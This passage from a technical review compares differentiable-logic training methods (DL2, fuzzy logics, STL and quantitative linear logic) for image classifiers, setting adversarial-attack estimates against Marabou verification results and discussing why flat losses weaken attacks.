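|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.50 | 79.68 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| DL2 | 93.07 | 100 | 73 | 283 | 144 |
| Fuzzy | 94.87 | 100 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

The attack found no violations for either logically trained network, but Marabou found violations for more than half of the 500 images. For the ordinary network, the attack found violations for about a fifth of the images, although all 500 had one.

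A flat loss would explain much of this. According to the paper, the attack looks for the input with the largest logical loss, but both the DL2 loss and the fuzzy loss are constant wherever the specification holds. An attack that starts at such a point has no gradient to follow and depends on its random restarts. Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by minimising the loss of the negated specification, which has a gradient there.

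The published proof rates, 20.51 per cent for DL2 and 9.22 per cent for the fuzzy loss, exclude the images on which Marabou ran out of time. Over all 500 images, the rates are 14.6 and 5.4 per cent. The DL2 network has more proofs, but the fuzzy-loss network has slightly fewer disproofs, so the time-outs make it uncertain which network satisfies the specification on more images.

Both networks did much better in regions smaller than those they trained on. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Marabou proved the specification for 495 images with DL2 and 498 with the fuzzy loss. Training on a larger region than the application needs is therefore a practical way to obtain more proofs, though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

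### Quantitative linear logic and its rivals

Flinkow and colleagues (2026) compare quantitative linear logic (QLL), whose smooth connectives give every loss value a meaning, with DL2, four fuzzy logics and the Varnai–Dimarogonas version of STL. They use the software framework from *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), which combines differentiable logics with a search over boxes around the data. They average each result over five runs with different random starting weights.

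The study reports two attacks on each network, one using the loss that trained it and the other using the QLL loss. Marabou then tries to prove the specification on a random subset of the test images. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Specification | Training | Prediction accuracy | Holds, own attack | Holds, QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label scores highest (MNIST, ε = 0.2) | ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
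| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | fuzzy (all four) | 97.5–97.6 | 92.3–94.7 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2–0.5 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing and footwear stay apart (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1) | ordinary | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
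| True label scores at least 0.7 (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | ordinary | 97.6 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | STL and QLL | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 6.6 |

When each logic is tested with its own attack, the fuzzy logics look best on the first specification and QLL looks worst, but the proofs reverse this order. After fuzzy training, more than 99 per cent of the images had a violation, but the fuzzy attacks found one for fewer than 8 per cent. Even if the specifications held in every undecided case, DL2's attack would overstate satisfaction by 32 percentage points on the clothing specification and by 47 on the score threshold. Random testing is even weaker. For the ordinary network, 99.9 per cent of random inputs passed the clothing specification, but Marabou proved it for only 19 per cent of images.

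The QLL attack's results were closer to the proof results. Attack rates were also closer to proof rates for QLL-trained networks, though the gap on the first specification was still 22 points, with 30 per cent undecided.

QLL lowered accuracy by one or two points on the first two specifications, and it did not have an advantage on every specification. The score threshold has no connectives, so STL and QLL train with the same loss there. On a small set of dice photographs, the proof rate for the specification that a network must never report two opposite faces at once reached 82.9 per cent with QLL and 82.4 per cent with STL. The results also varied widely between runs. The 46.0 per cent for QLL in the table has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2's 10.4 per cent has one of 21.6 points.

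Two of the fuzzy logics, Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's, apparently had no effect on the dice task. The average prediction accuracy, the proof rate and their spreads all matched those of ordinary training to the last printed digit. This suggests that the logical loss never had a usable slope. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "not both faces" is fully true whenever the two faces' degrees of truth add up to at most 1, so the loss is flat at zero over that whole region.

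### Does soundness predict success?

The specifications that separate the logics most clearly contain no "or", so they can't be used to answer this question. "The true label scores highest" joins many comparisons with "and", which every fuzzy logic handles correctly. Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics are therefore as sound as Gödel's on this task, and all of them failed completely.

Soundness did not visibly help where the specifications do contain "or". An unsound logic did best on the traffic signs. In another dice task, the network had to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. Marabou's proof rates were 3.2 per cent for DL2, 2.9 for Gödel's logic, 5.9 for Łukasiewicz's, 10.6 for STL and 14.7 for QLL, compared with 6.2 per cent for ordinary training. The test set had 68 photographs and the standard deviations were 3 to 10 points, so these differences mean little.

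QLL's version of cross-entropy, the most successful loss on the first specification in the table, is never zero, so its truth set does not affect training. Maximising cross-entropy over nearby inputs and then minimising it over the weights is also the standard form of adversarial training, which may explain much of QLL's lead on this specification.

The slope of the loss explains the results better. On the score-threshold specification, DL2 differs from STL and QLL only in having a hinge, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. The proof rate was 24.2 per cent with the hinge and 93.4 per cent without it. On Fashion-MNIST the rates were 15.2 and 99.0 per cent. The hinge makes zero mean "true" in DL2, but it also removes the gradient for both the attack and the weights once the specification holds at the current input. This specification exaggerates the benefit of keeping a gradient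 after that point, because a network can meet it by raising all its scores together, without distinguishing the digits any better.

The comparison is also not quite fair to DL2. As in 2024, the attack maximises the loss of the specification, whereas DL2's original search minimises the loss of the specification's negation. The 2026 study doesn't test DL2 with its original search, so the low proof rates may reflect the weak attack more than the DL2 loss.

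The evidence on other theoretical properties is mixed. Varnai and Dimarogonas argued that improving any part of an "and" should improve the whole. The 2024 study found that product logic, the one fuzzy logic with this property, did not perform best, and concluded that strong slopes matter more. Flinkow and colleagues interpret their 2026 results as confirming that the property is important, but product logic did as badly in those results as the fuzzy logics that lack it.

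Differences in tuning make all these rankings less certain. The 2026 study used the same balance between the two losses for every logic and did no tuning for individual logics, but the best balance may differ between logics. The 2019 and 2024 studies reported the late training epoch with the highest product of prediction accuracy and satisfaction, which favours logics whose own attack is weak. In the 2019 study, the work of Li and colleagues and the QLL study, the researchers' own method also got the best results. The 2024 comparison did not include a method designed by its researchers, and it found no overall winner. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which differentiable logic suits this kind of training best.

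A direct test of soundness, which none of these studies ran, would change only the rule for "or". One could train two networks with Łukasiewicz's logic on a specification with a forbidden gap, one with the logic's usual "or" and the other with the maximum, and then apply the same attack and verifier to both.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training with a translated loss as the weakest form of property-based training. Certified training and training on interval bounds give stronger guarantees but can usually handle only a limited range of specifications, so they suit developers who need proofs more than expressive specifications.
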